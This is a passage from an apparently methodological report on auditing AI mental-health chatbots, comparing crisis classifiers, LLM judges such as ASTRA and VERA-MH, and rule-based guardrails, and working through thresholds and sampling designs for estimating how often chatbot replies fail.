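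A trained classifier gets its criteria from labelled examples. Cerebral used a simple type, logistic regression, as a second step after the word list. Training gives a weight to each phrase of up to five words, and most of the weights are zero. The software adds up the weights of the phrases in a new message and converts the sum into a probability. The software could in principle show reviewers the phrases that contributed most. Classifiers built on neural networks can recognise more ways of saying the same thing, but they have no list of phrase weights to show reviewers.

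A classifier can score well on a test set and still miss obvious cases. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text Psychometrics* that a classifier for eating and body image concerns can miss the word "anorexia" if few messages in the test set contain it. They suggest running the classifier on a list of terms that experts consider typical of the problem, which a service could do in an afternoon.

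Ready-made classifiers are appealing because they need no training data. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for example, is an online service that scores text in categories such as self-harm, harassment and violence. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma on 258 counselling transcripts. The counsellors were human, and 104 of the transcripts came from a collection of poor counselling. Two of the researchers labelled the transcripts by hand. The team also trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on a separate set of mental health answers to see whether specialised training would help.

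| System | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 9% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B, specially trained | 51% | 35% |

The last column is calculated from the study's figures for balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Kim and colleagues emphasise that the specially trained model found the most harmful responses, but the last column shows that it also flagged over a third of the harmless ones. Llama Guard did hardly better than flagging a third of the responses at random. About 90% of its flags came from a category for specialised advice, which is a normal part of counselling.

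The study describes its labels inconsistently, in one place as marking sensitive content under OpenAI's categories and in another as marking toxic or inappropriate responses by the therapist. A transcript about a client's violent father could be positive under only the first description, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. Still, nobody designed these filters to judge counselling, and the results give no reason to think they can. The filters also don't show which passage caused a flag, so a reviewer would have to search the transcript for it.

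### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training examples, it can read a whole conversation, and clinicians can change its criteria by editing a text.

The Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application (ASTRA), developed at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, is a judge of this kind. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested it on 100 invented conversations between users and an AI therapist. Three licensed clinicians wrote the conversations, about half with 15 to 30 turns and the rest with 31 to 60. They were instructed to make half of the risky behaviour subtle, such as a user calling life pointless, and half overt.

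Two raters then labelled each conversation in eight categories, four for the user and four for the AI, and a third person settled their disagreements. ASTRA sent the same conversations to GPT-5-Chat with the definitions the raters had used. The team first had to replace the cloud service's standard content filter with a more permissive one so that the model could process text about suicide.

| Category | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
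|---|---|---|
| User: thoughts of self-harm | 100% (84–100) | 100% |
| User: thoughts of harming others | 94% (71–100) | 98% |
| User: flirting | 100% (79–100) | 98% |
| User: using the tool for something else | 85% (55–98) | 98% |
| AI: poor response to self-harm | 74% (54–90) | 100% |
| AI: poor response to thoughts of harming others | 93% (68–100) | 99% |
| AI: flirting | 94% (71–100) | 100% |
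| AI: rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 68% (46–85) | 99% |

Szoke and colleagues highlight the judge's perfect result for users' thoughts of self-harm. For an audit, the AI's poor responses to self-harm matter more, and the judge missed about a quarter of those (the published figures imply that it found 17 of 23). A likely reason is that many poor responses are poor because of what they leave out, which the judge can recognise only by working out what a good reply would have contained.

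A service could address this by sending reviewers every conversation in which the judge detects thoughts of self-harm, however it rates the AI's reply. Reviewers would then catch some of the failures the judge misses, but they would also read many conversations that the AI had handled well.

The perfect specificity for poor responses to self-harm is based on only 77 conversations, and its interval goes down to 95%. If 2% of a service's conversations contained such a failure, 23% of the tool's flags would be correct at a specificity of 95%, compared with 94% at a specificity of 99.9%. The test is therefore too small to show whether reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms or almost none.

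ASTRA returns only a yes or no for each category, so the reviewer learns that the AI responded poorly to self-harm in a conversation of up to 60 turns, but not where. Szoke and colleagues say their findings do not show that ASTRA is ready for use on real conversations.

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) gives more specific reasons for its ratings. It is an open-source test from Spring Health that runs simulated users against a chatbot. Although it is not an audit tool, its judge does the same job as one in an audit. The judge rates each conversation on five points, including whether the chatbot asked about suicide when it should have and whether it guided the user to human help. The judge fills in a 30-item form to reach these ratings, so developers can see which item led to a bad one.

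*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of the judge matched individual clinicians on only 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the point rated, and was generally more lenient. Both gave the top rating in 162 comparisons, but in another 143 the judge gave it where the clinician had seen a neutral reply or a missed opportunity.

The team then revised the criteria and the judge, and trained the clinicians more thoroughly. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes the next test, in which three of six clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. The judge now gave the same rating as an individual clinician in 83% of comparisons, as often as two clinicians agreed with each other. Because all three changes were made before this test, it is unclear how much of the improvement was due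 to the judge.

The judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians themselves. The majority view of three people is steadier than one person's and easier to agree with, so the higher figure does not make the judge better than a clinician. When the researchers treated the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76.

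A majority of the clinicians gave the worst rating, "high potential for harm", 106 times. These are the ratings an audit most needs to catch. Four language models, each tested as the judge, caught between 82 and 90 of them (77% to 85%). All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together, which may have raised agreement above what a service would get from outsiders.

### Clinician-written rules

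An LLM judge produces a verdict on a conversation in one step, so a reviewer who disagrees can't tell whether the model misinterpreted the user, missed part of the reply or misapplied the criterion.

The system by Lyu and colleagues, whose four checks the previous section described, separates these steps. A language model first answers fifteen factual questions about an exchange, such as whether the user mentions lethal means. A text search for the American emergency numbers 988 and 911 supplies a sixteenth fact. Fixed rules then turn the facts into a verdict, so the same facts always produce the same verdict. A reviewer can see which rule fired and the facts behind it. The developers need to fix the questions if a fact is wrong, and the clinicians need to fix the rule if the facts are right but the verdict is wrong.

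The researchers also gave the rules to the same language model and had it judge 294 exchanges directly. The two methods reached the same outcome in only 104. Among 65 replies that contained an emergency number, the judge flagged 55 for lacking a crisis resource. When the researchers simply asked the model whether the reply contained such a resource, it answered yes for 54 of those 55. When allowed to explain its reasoning, the judge still flagged 54 of the 65. A judge's explanation can help a reviewer find the relevant passage, but it is weak evidence that the judge has applied the criterion correctly.

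The rules were less accurate than the judge on the crisis-resource check, the only check the researchers could compare with clinicians' labels. Of 81 messages that did not need a crisis resource, the rules wrongly required one for 39 and the judge for 23. Each method missed 2 of the 13 real violations.

Many of the rules' false alarms on harmless messages come from how the system handles unknown facts. If the model can't determine how distressed a user is, the rules treat the distress as severe. On 500 borderline prompts, the system blocked 80 replies under this policy. It would have blocked 24 if it had treated unknown facts as harmless. If it had instead sent every exchange with an unknown fact to human reviewers, they would have had to read 431 of the 500.

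The system is a guardrail, which acts before the user sees the reply. Lyu and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether its record of facts helps an independent auditor find errors. It plausibly would, because reviewers can check a fact such as "the reply contains no referral" in seconds.

### CMD-1, a filter followed by a classifier

Running a large language model on every message is slow and costs money, so many services screen messages with a cheaper filter first. Sword Health's software runs a small classifier before its verification step. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitoring system of the chatbot Ash has a fast first stage designed to miss little, followed by a slower language model that removes false alarms.

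Cerebral's Crisis Message Detector-1 (CMD-1) is older and simpler, but Swaminathan and colleagues published enough numbers to follow messages through both of its stages, a word list and then a logistic regression. CMD-1 is an example of crisis-message triage. Its aim was to quickly find suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence and self-injury in messages that patients wrote to human clinicians, not to a chatbot. The table shows what happened to all messages that patients sent in October 2022. Numbers marked "about" are calculated from the published rates.

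| | Messages | Crisis messages among them |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the word list | 92,676 | 4 or 28 |
| Passed the word list | 9,795 | 529 |
| – of these, flagged by the classifier | about 780 | about 516 |
| – of these, not flagged | about 9,010 | about 13 |
| All messages | 102,471 | 533 or 557 |

With the classifier added, the crisis team read about 1.5 messages for each real crisis, compared with about 19 if it had received everything that passed the word-list filter. The positive predictive value was 66%, which is high for something so rare.

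It also looks impossible at first, because the paper's figures imply a positive predictive value of only 15%. The paper gives a base rate of 0.55%, a sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity of 97%. Out of 100,000 messages, 550 would be crises, and the software would flag about 534 of them. It would also flag 3% of the 99,450 harmless messages, or 2,984.

The 97% specificity describes the classifier alone, on the messages that had passed the word list. The classifier wrongly flagged about 266 of the 9,266 harmless messages in that group. The word list had already removed more than 90,000 other harmless messages, so the specificity of the whole system was about 99.7%, which is consistent with the paper's daily figures of 99.4% to 99.9%. Anyone planning an audit from published results needs to check which messages a specificity covers, because applying the 97% to all harmless messages here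 would have predicted about 3,600 flags a month instead of 780.

The first row of the table has two numbers because the paper gives conflicting counts of the crisis messages that the word list stopped. The count is 28 in its table of message characteristics but four in its failure analysis, which covers 17 missed crises. Four is the better guess because the other published results mostly fit it. For example, the word list's reported sensitivity is 99.3%, but it would have been 95% with 28 misses. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The system as a whole caught 97% of known crises if four is right and 93% if 28 is.

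Both percentages may be too high. Staff read the unflagged messages as part of their ordinary work, but nobody labelled them systematically for the study. The researchers learned of a missed crisis only if other staff noticed it and passed it to the crisis team, as company policy required. They assumed every other unflagged message was harmless.

The alert was a post in Slack, the workplace chat program. It contained the patient's message, the time, identification numbers and a link to the patient's record. Two buttons let the crisis specialist mark the message as "appropriately flagged" or "inappropriately flagged", and the software stored the answer for measuring and retraining the model. As the paper describes it, the post included neither the matching phrase nor the probability. This hardly matters for a single short message, because the specialist can see the reason for the flag by reading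 it, but it would matter a lot for a chatbot conversation of 60 turns.

The daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's decision was between 8 and 13 minutes. Before CMD-1, the response time averaged over 9 hours. The improvement is surely large, but the two figures are not comparable, because a few messages that wait all weekend can push an average up to many hours even if most are answered much sooner. Most of the remaining delay came from the software, which checked for new messages only every ten minutes. Once an alert appeared, a specialist typically dealt with it within a minute.

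For an audit of AI counselling, the buttons are the most useful part to copy because they produce a steady supply of labelled cases with almost no extra effort. However, the second stage would have to examine the chatbot's reply as well as the user's message, and any word list applied before that stage should not filter out conversations merely because the user sounded calm.

### Where to set the threshold

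Lowering the flagging threshold finds more failures but gives reviewers more to read. Each additional failure usually takes more reading to find, because the clearest cases are flagged first. The example below uses a hypothetical service with 10,000 conversations, 200 of which contain a failure.

| Threshold | Flagged | Failures found | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 120 | 80 | 30 |
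| Medium | 400 | 170 | 30 | 230 |
| Low | 1,500 | 194 | 6 | 1,306 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds 50 more failures but adds 200 false alarms, or four per extra failure found. Lowering it from medium to low finds another 24 failures but adds 1,076 false alarms, or about 45 per extra failure. Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a failure compared with reading a conversation unnecessarily, which software can't determine.

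Cerebral asked six people, including clinicians, managers and data scientists, how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing their answers, they settled on 20. By that standard, the medium threshold is the best of the three in the table.

If the software gives trustworthy probabilities, the ratio also gives a threshold for flagging. Suppose a message has probability *p* of being a crisis. The expected loss is 20*p* if it is left unflagged and 1 − *p* if it is flagged. Flagging is better when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so the threshold is *p* = 1/21, or about 0.048.

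This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the messages it scores at 0.05 are crises. Cerebral's researchers instead searched their data for the threshold with the lowest total penalty for errors, and report using 0.01.

That figure seems inconsistent with the median score of harmless messages in October 2022, which the researchers report as 0.019. If that median is correct, more than half of these messages scored above 0.01, so the software should have flagged over half of them instead of 3%. The team may have retrained the model before using it and published some scores from the earlier version. In any case, other services shouldn't copy the 0.01, though they can copy the question put to the six people.

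A judge that outputs only yes or no, like ASTRA, has no threshold to adjust. Its operators can instead reword the criteria, or run the judge several times and flag a conversation if any run returns yes. With VERA-MH's ratings, a service could flag only "high potential for harm" or also the next level, "suboptimal but low potential for harm". In the study by Bentley and colleagues, including the second level would have raised the share of one judge's ratings that were flagged from 22% to 58%.

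### Why results from enriched test sets do not carry over

Failures are rare, so researchers usually test their software on sets to which they have added many positive cases. As earlier sections showed, this inflates positive predictive value. Recalculating with the real base rate corrects for the added cases, but not for differences in the harmless text. Enriched sets often contain a different kind of harmless text from real conversations, which changes the software's specificity.

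CMD-1 had a specificity of 12% on its first test set and 97% in live use. The researchers first labelled 596 random messages that had passed the word list, and found only 17 crisis messages. To find more, they looked up patients who had reported a crisis and labelled everything they had written in the previous seven days. This added 365 crisis messages, but also 241 harmless ones from people who were close to a crisis. One of these people wrote of no longer wanting anything and added "I sense a danger". The model flagged nearly all of the harmless messages in the test set, so the test greatly understated its specificity in live use.

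Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the larger share of harmless messages in live use. But that share can't affect specificity, which is calculated from the harmless messages alone. To support their explanation, they removed harmless messages from the live data until the proportions matched the first test, and overall accuracy dropped to the earlier level. They measured accuracy as the chance that a random crisis message scores higher than a random harmless one, which shouldn't change either if harmless messages are removed at random. Perhaps they removed only messages that the model had classified correctly, which would have left the hard ones. Their other explanation, that the harmless messages in the first test were more difficult, is enough to explain the difference by itself.

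Enriched sets can also make software look too good. Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for the health technology company Verily, tested the company's crisis filter on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. The harmless half was about things such as appointments, insurance and laboratory results. The filter's sensitivity and specificity were both 99%, but the researchers calculate that its positive predictive value would be 72% if 2% of messages were crises.

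In the next test, on 794 messages from a collection by the chip company NVIDIA, the filter's sensitivity stayed at 98% but its specificity fell to 86%. At that specificity, if 2% of messages warranted a flag, only about 12% of the flagged messages would be correctly flagged. These lower figures are probably closer to what a counselling service would see, because users of a counselling chatbot mostly write about being unhappy, not about insurance.

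One tool's results can vary widely between tests. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 42% of the crises in Verily's messages, 88% of those in the NVIDIA collection, and 9% of the harmful responses in the counselling transcripts of Kim and colleagues. The tests measured different things. Verily's crises included neglect, psychosis and eating disorders, not all of which are covered by the endpoint's categories, and the third test was about counsellors' behaviour. A service that knew only one of these percentages could not have predicted how the endpoint would perform elsewhere.

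Test sets can be more realistic, as when Sword Health had clinicians label conversations in which only 3.7% of turns were unsafe. A service can also measure its own specificity without a test set, because reviewers read the flagged conversations anyway. If they find 266 false alarms among 100,000 mostly harmless messages, specificity is about 99.7%, and the few missed crises among the unflagged messages barely change that figure. But the service can't calculate sensitivity from the flagged conversations alone.

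### Rechecking flags after a change

A service that has measured how well its flags work can't rely on the result for long, because developers replace the counselling model, the judge's provider withdraws an old version, somebody rewords a prompt, or users start to write differently.

Some chatbots' replies are harder to judge than others. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, the judge's agreement with the majority of clinicians was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The clinicians also agreed with each other most on GPT-4o, and during practice they had disagreed more about chatbots that gave longer replies with more parts. The study had only 30 conversations per chatbot, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a service that switched from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 could see its number of flags change just because the judge had become less accurate.

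Replacing the judge has a similar effect. Bentley and colleagues used four language models to judge the same conversations with the same form, and agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. Much of the disagreement comes from real differences between the models, because each model's results agreed at 0.92 or better across five runs.

Rewording the questions that a language model answers can affect how many replies are blocked more than revising the rules does. Lyu and colleagues made both changes at once, and the share of blocked replies in the same 500 exchanges rose from 6% to 16%. Applying the new rules to the old answers changed only one outcome. Nearly all of the increase came from the new wording, which led the model to leave one of the questions undetermined in 56 exchanges. The researchers could trace the cause because their system records every fact, whereas with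 an ordinary judge they would have seen only that the number of flags had gone up.

Before switching to a new version of the flagging software, a team can run the old and new versions on a set of conversations that reviewers have already labelled. Reviewers then need to read only the conversations on which the versions differ. This works for a new judge or prompt, but a new counselling model requires reviewers to label a fresh batch, because the stored replies come from the old model.

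Some of the differences will be due to chance. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, depending on a setting that controls randomness. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the judge gave identical results in three runs with this setting at its minimum. At a higher setting, its outcome changed between runs for 30 of 294 exchanges. A service should run the old version twice before comparing it with the new one, so that it knows how many differences to expect from chance.

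The same caution applies to daily monitoring. Within one month, CMD-1's daily positive predictive value ranged from 48% to 85%, and its daily sensitivity from 89% to 100%. With about 25 flags and 18 crises a day, two missed messages are enough to lower sensitivity to 89%. One bad day is no reason to change the software, but someone should still read the messages the software missed.

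## How to choose which conversations to read

Even with flagging software, a service has to decide whether its reviewers read only flagged conversations, a random selection or a mixture. This choice determines what the service can learn from their work.

A hypothetical service has 100,000 conversations in a month. Fifty of them (0.05%) contain a failure, but nobody at the service knows this. The reviewers can read 600 conversations, which takes 50 hours at five minutes each.

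### Simple random sampling

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the service can estimate the share of failures among all conversations from the share among those read. It needs no flags or adjustments, and it can use the same readings to estimate other things, such as how often the chatbot gave a crisis number. The service must draw the sample from a complete list, including conversations that ended in a crash or that the flagging software failed to score.

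This method finds very few rare failures. Each randomly chosen conversation has a 0.9995 probability of not being one of the 50 failures, so the probability that a sample of 600 contains none is 0.9995^600, or 74%. (The random sample of Ash conversations described in the next section was the same size.) To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the reviewers would need to read about 6,000 conversations, which would take 500 hours.

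Finding one failure would not help much either, because one in 600 corresponds to 167 in 100,000, more than three times the true number. Each failure adds 167 to the estimate, so a sample of this size can never give a figure close to 50.

### The rule of three

A sample without failures still limits how common they can be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations contain no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the upper 95% bound. For 600 conversations, the bound is 0.5%, or 500 failures in 100,000 conversations. The service could rule out a rate of 1%, but not one ten times the true rate.

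*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the warning that observing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. The usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / *n*), makes this mistake easy because it gives zero plus or minus zero for a sample without failures. With one failure in 600, it runs from −0.16% to 0.49%.

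Better formulas are easy to find in statistical software. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares several in simulations. In some cases with fewer than 50 observations and a rate near 0% or 100%, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only about 60% of the time. The Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals all did much better. One failure in 600 still leaves reviewers very unsure of the true rate, with a Wilson interval of about 30 to 940 failures per 100,000.

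### Why flagged conversations alone give no rate

Now suppose the service's software flags 2,000 conversations, containing 45 of the 50 failures. If the reviewers spend all 600 readings on randomly chosen flagged conversations, they should find 13 or 14 failures.

As in the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, the failure rate among the flagged conversations is misleadingly high. Here it is 2.25%, or 45 times the overall rate. The reviewers can't correct for this because they read only flagged conversations. They would find the same 13 or 14 failures whether the other 98,000 conversations contained 5 failures (an overall rate of 0.05%) or 500 (about 0.55%).

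User complaints have a similar defect, since many people who receive a bad reply never complain. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. These estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. There is no reason to assume that complaints about a counselling chatbot are a better guide than reports about images, though they may be.

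### Stratified sampling

A stratified sample divides the conversations into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Every conversation must belong to exactly one stratum. The reviewers can then read far more flagged conversations than chance would give them and still estimate the overall rate. The estimate is:

estimated failures = sum over strata of (size of stratum × failures found ÷ number read)

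Suppose the reviewers read 400 flagged and 200 unflagged conversations.

| Stratum | Conversations | Read | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 400 | 9 | 45 |
| Unflagged | 98,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 600 | 9 | 45 |

The estimated rate is 0.045%, very close to the true 0.05%, but the reviewers have no way of knowing that. The Wilson interval for the flagged stratum runs from about 24 to 84 failures. For the unflagged stratum, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5%, which is 1,470 failures. Nearly all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the conversations that the software did not flag.

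The same estimate can be calculated from individual conversations. A flagged conversation had a 400 in 2,000 chance of selection, so each one read stands for five. An unflagged conversation had a 200 in 98,000 chance, so each one read stands for 490. Weighting each failure by the inverse of its chance of selection and adding the weights gives 9 × 5 = 45. This method is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and it works for any design in which every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

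The reviewers have only about a 1% chance of coming across one of the five unflagged failures. If they did, its weight would make it count as 490 failures and raise the estimate to about 535. Statisticians call the method unbiased because its estimates are right on average over many samples. Here, about 99 in 100 samples would miss the unflagged failures completely, and the other would overstate their number about a hundredfold.

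For the weighting to work, the service has to record each conversation's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because the flags may change later. If a colleague passes on a worrying transcript, reviewers should read it but leave it out of the estimate, because it had no known chance of selection.

It also helps to mix the two strata in the reading queue and hide which is which. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who label rare cases tend to answer "no" more often and so miss more of them. A separate pile of 200 unflagged conversations would encourage this bias.

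### How to divide the readings

The 400 and 200 in the example are arbitrary. The simplest principled choice is proportional allocation, which gives each stratum the same share of the readings as it has of the conversations. The other classic choice is Neyman allocation, which minimises the uncertainty of the overall estimate. It gives each stratum readings in proportion to its size multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the stratum's failure rate.

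The table compares five ways to allocate 600 readings for the invented service. The standard error measures how far the estimated total tends to be from the true total, giving more weight to large errors.

| Design | Flagged read | Unflagged read | Failures the reviewers should find | Standard error of estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 12 | about 588 | 0.3 | 91 |
| Proportional | 12 | 588 | 0.3 | 90 |
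| Two-thirds flagged | 400 | 200 | 9 | 52 |
| Neyman | 179 | 421 | 4 | 41 |
| Flagged only | 600 | 0 | 13.5 | no estimate |

The best split for estimating the total assigns 70% of the readings to conversations that almost never contain a failure, and reviewers find fewer than half as many failures with it as with the 400/200 split. A service therefore has to decide how much it values estimating the total and how much it values finding failures before choosing a split. If the true total is 50, none of these standard errors is small enough for a useful estimate.

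Neyman allocation also requires knowing the failure rate in each stratum, which is what the service wants to find out. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, say the method is generally infeasible for monitoring software in use, because estimating those rates would itself take many labels. If the unflagged conversations contained 500 failures instead of five, the best split would be 24 flagged and 576 unflagged. A planner who assumed the unflagged conversations contained no failures would read none of them and never discover the mistake.

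A more practical approach is to decide how many failures among the unflagged conversations would alarm the service, then use the rule of three to calculate how many conversations to read. To show that there are no more than 100 failures among the 98,000, reviewers would have to read 2,940 conversations without finding one. At 200 a month, this would take nearly 15 months. The service can combine results from those months only if the chatbot, the flags and the users stay much the same, and most chatbots change sooner than that.

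### Risk-weighted sampling

If the flagging software gives a score as well as a yes or no, the service can make higher-scoring conversations more likely to be selected. This is risk-weighted sampling, which statisticians call importance sampling. Like stratified sampling, it can estimate the overall failure rate, because the service weights each failure by the inverse of that conversation's chance of selection.

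Pinterest has run such a system daily for over a year. Leaving aside its adjustment for how often users see an item, the weight that determines an item's chance of selection is:

weight = score^γ + ε

The exponent γ (gamma) controls how strongly the score affects an item's chance of being sampled. At zero, the score has no effect. At one, an item that scores 0.8 is about four times as likely to enter the sample as one that scores 0.2, and at four it is about 256 times as likely. The small constant ε (epsilon) gives even items with a score near zero some chance. Items without a score get a typical one, so that new content isn't left out.

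Adding the scores to sampling by views raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. But relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate worse. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Raising γ from zero to one narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and raising it to two narrowed it by a further 15%. At four, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at one, and more than 1.5 times as wide as with no score.

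As with the 490 above, the reason is that under extreme weighting, a violation with a low score almost never enters the sample, but when it does, it may count as thousands of violations.

When the researchers made the simulated risk scores less accurate, the method's estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, though the intervals became up to 63% wider. A service with an outdated risk score would therefore still get an unbiased estimate, but it would have to read more conversations to reach the same precision.

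Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, recommend combining the two designs by dividing items into strata and weighting by risk within each one. They tested this on six datasets, none of them about counselling. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, risk weighting alone was slightly worse than a random sample, while the combined design was as precise as a random sample about 65% larger. On handwritten digits with 80 labels, risk weighting alone did better than the combination. For a counselling service that is just starting, two or three strata are probably enough. They are easier to explain, and a mistake in the weights is easier to notice.

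### Several conversations from one user

The calculations so far treat conversations as independent, but a user who asks the chatbot for reassurance every night may receive the same bad answer each time. A reviewer who has read one of these conversations learns little from reading the others.

Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect. If the sample contains *m* conversations from each user, and *r* is the correlation between the labels of conversations from the same user, then:

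effective number of readings = number read ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose the 600 conversations come from 60 users with ten each, and *r* is 0.3. The divisor is 3.7, so the 600 readings carry about as much information as 162 from different users. If the reviewers found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be nearly 2% instead of 0.5%. The 0.3 is a guess, and a service would need to estimate *r* from its own labels.

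One solution is to draw users at random, read one conversation from each, and weight it by the number of conversations that user had. The weights are needed because any given conversation from a heavy user is less likely to be selected. For example, if 900 users have one conversation each and 100 users have 41 each, there are 5,000 conversations in total. If failures occur only among the heavy users, in 2% of their conversations, the overall rate is 1.64%, but reading one conversation per user without weights would give 0.2% on average.

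The service could also estimate the share of users who experienced at least one failure. Clinicians may find this more useful than the share of conversations with a failure, because ten failures with one user call for a different response from one failure with each of ten users. Estimating it requires reading all of each selected user's conversations, or enough of them to make a reasonable estimate.

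### When to oversample a group

Oversampling means reading more conversations from a group than its share of the total. It makes sense when the service needs a separate estimate for the group, or suspects that failures there are more common, more harmful or harder for the software to detect.

If 3,000 of the 100,000 conversations are with minors, a simple random sample of 600 would include about 18 of them, and finding no failures in those 18 would put an upper bound of about 15% on the failure rate for minors. If the service instead reads 300 conversations with minors and 300 others and finds no failures, the bound for minors falls to 1%, but the bound for everyone else rises from about 0.5% to 1%. In the overall estimate, each conversation with a minor then counts as 10 conversations and each of the others as about 323.

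New users are worth oversampling if the chatbot adapts to information about each person, since it has none about them yet. Morrin's account of users who drift towards a crisis over weeks is a reason to oversample long-standing users too. For languages other than English, the main worry is that the flagging software was trained mostly on English and misses problems. Reviewers should therefore draw the extra conversations in those languages largely from unflagged ones, and the service needs reviewers who speak the language well.

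It is worth reading extra conversations from a new model version in its first weeks, when it may handle only a small share of them. If reviewers read 300 of its conversations and find no failures, its failure rate is probably below 1%, but this would not show that it is safer than the old version. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had halved a failure rate of 0.05%, reviewers would need to read about 94,000 random conversations from each version. Pinterest can detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next, but it uses a language model to label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy.

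Groups overlap. For example, a new user may also be a minor who writes in Spanish. The service should therefore assign each conversation a single probability of selection before drawing the sample. It can then calculate rates for any group from the same sample, as Pinterest does for countries and parts of its app.

The bootstrap, a popular method for calculating uncertainty intervals, can mislead when a rate comes from a small group. It repeatedly resamples the labels the service already has and measures how much the result varies. If none of those labels is a failure, no resample will contain one, so the uncertainty appears to be zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes similar problems in small subgroups and switches to Bayesian intervals when any count is in single digits.

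### Correcting an LLM judge's rate

An LLM judge can label all 100,000 conversations, but the estimate still needs a few hundred human readings because the judge makes mistakes that don't average out as it labels more conversations.

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses human labels to measure the judge's error and subtracts it:

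estimate = judge's rate over all conversations − (judge's rate in the sample − reviewers' rate in the sample)

The sample must be random, and the judge must not have been trained or tuned on it. The method requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the idea to other statistics and note that survey statisticians already knew the formula for averages as the difference estimator.

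Take a second invented service where failures are more common. The judge flags 1.8% of its 100,000 conversations, and reviewers read a random 1,000.

| | Reviewers find a failure | Reviewers find none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Judge does not flag | 2 | 978 | 980 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

In the sample, the judge's rate is 2.0% and the reviewers' rate is 1.2%, so the judge overstates the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from 1.8% gives an estimate of 1.0%.

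The corrected estimate is no more precise than one based on the reviewers' labels alone. Its 95% interval is 1.0% plus or minus 0.7 points, compared with 1.2% plus or minus 0.7 points without the judge. The judge and the reviewers disagreed 12 times, and the reviewers found 12 failures, so measuring the judge's error is as hard as measuring the failure rate directly. When failures are rare, this basic version helps only if disagreements are even rarer than failures.

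A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's two rates by a weight that is lower when the judge's labels follow the reviewers' less closely. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. In this example the best weight is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 1.1% plus or minus about 0.5 points. Reaching that precision without the judge would have taken nearly 1,700 readings.

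But the service could do better by using the judge to choose what to read. If the reviewers read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations, and the failure rate in each group matched the table, the interval would be about plus or minus 0.4 points and the reviewers would find about 250 failures instead of 12.

### Where the correction breaks down

Prediction-powered inference does much worse at the first service, which had 50 failures in 100,000 conversations. If its judge is the software that flagged 2,000 conversations (2.0%), the standard error is about six times as large as with the reviewers' labels alone. A random sample of 600 would contain about 12 flagged conversations, probably all harmless. If it happened to contain 15 (2.5%), the basic estimate of the failure rate would be 2.0% − 2.5% = −0.5%. If it happened to contain 9 (1.5%), the estimate would be +0.5%, ten times the true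 rate.

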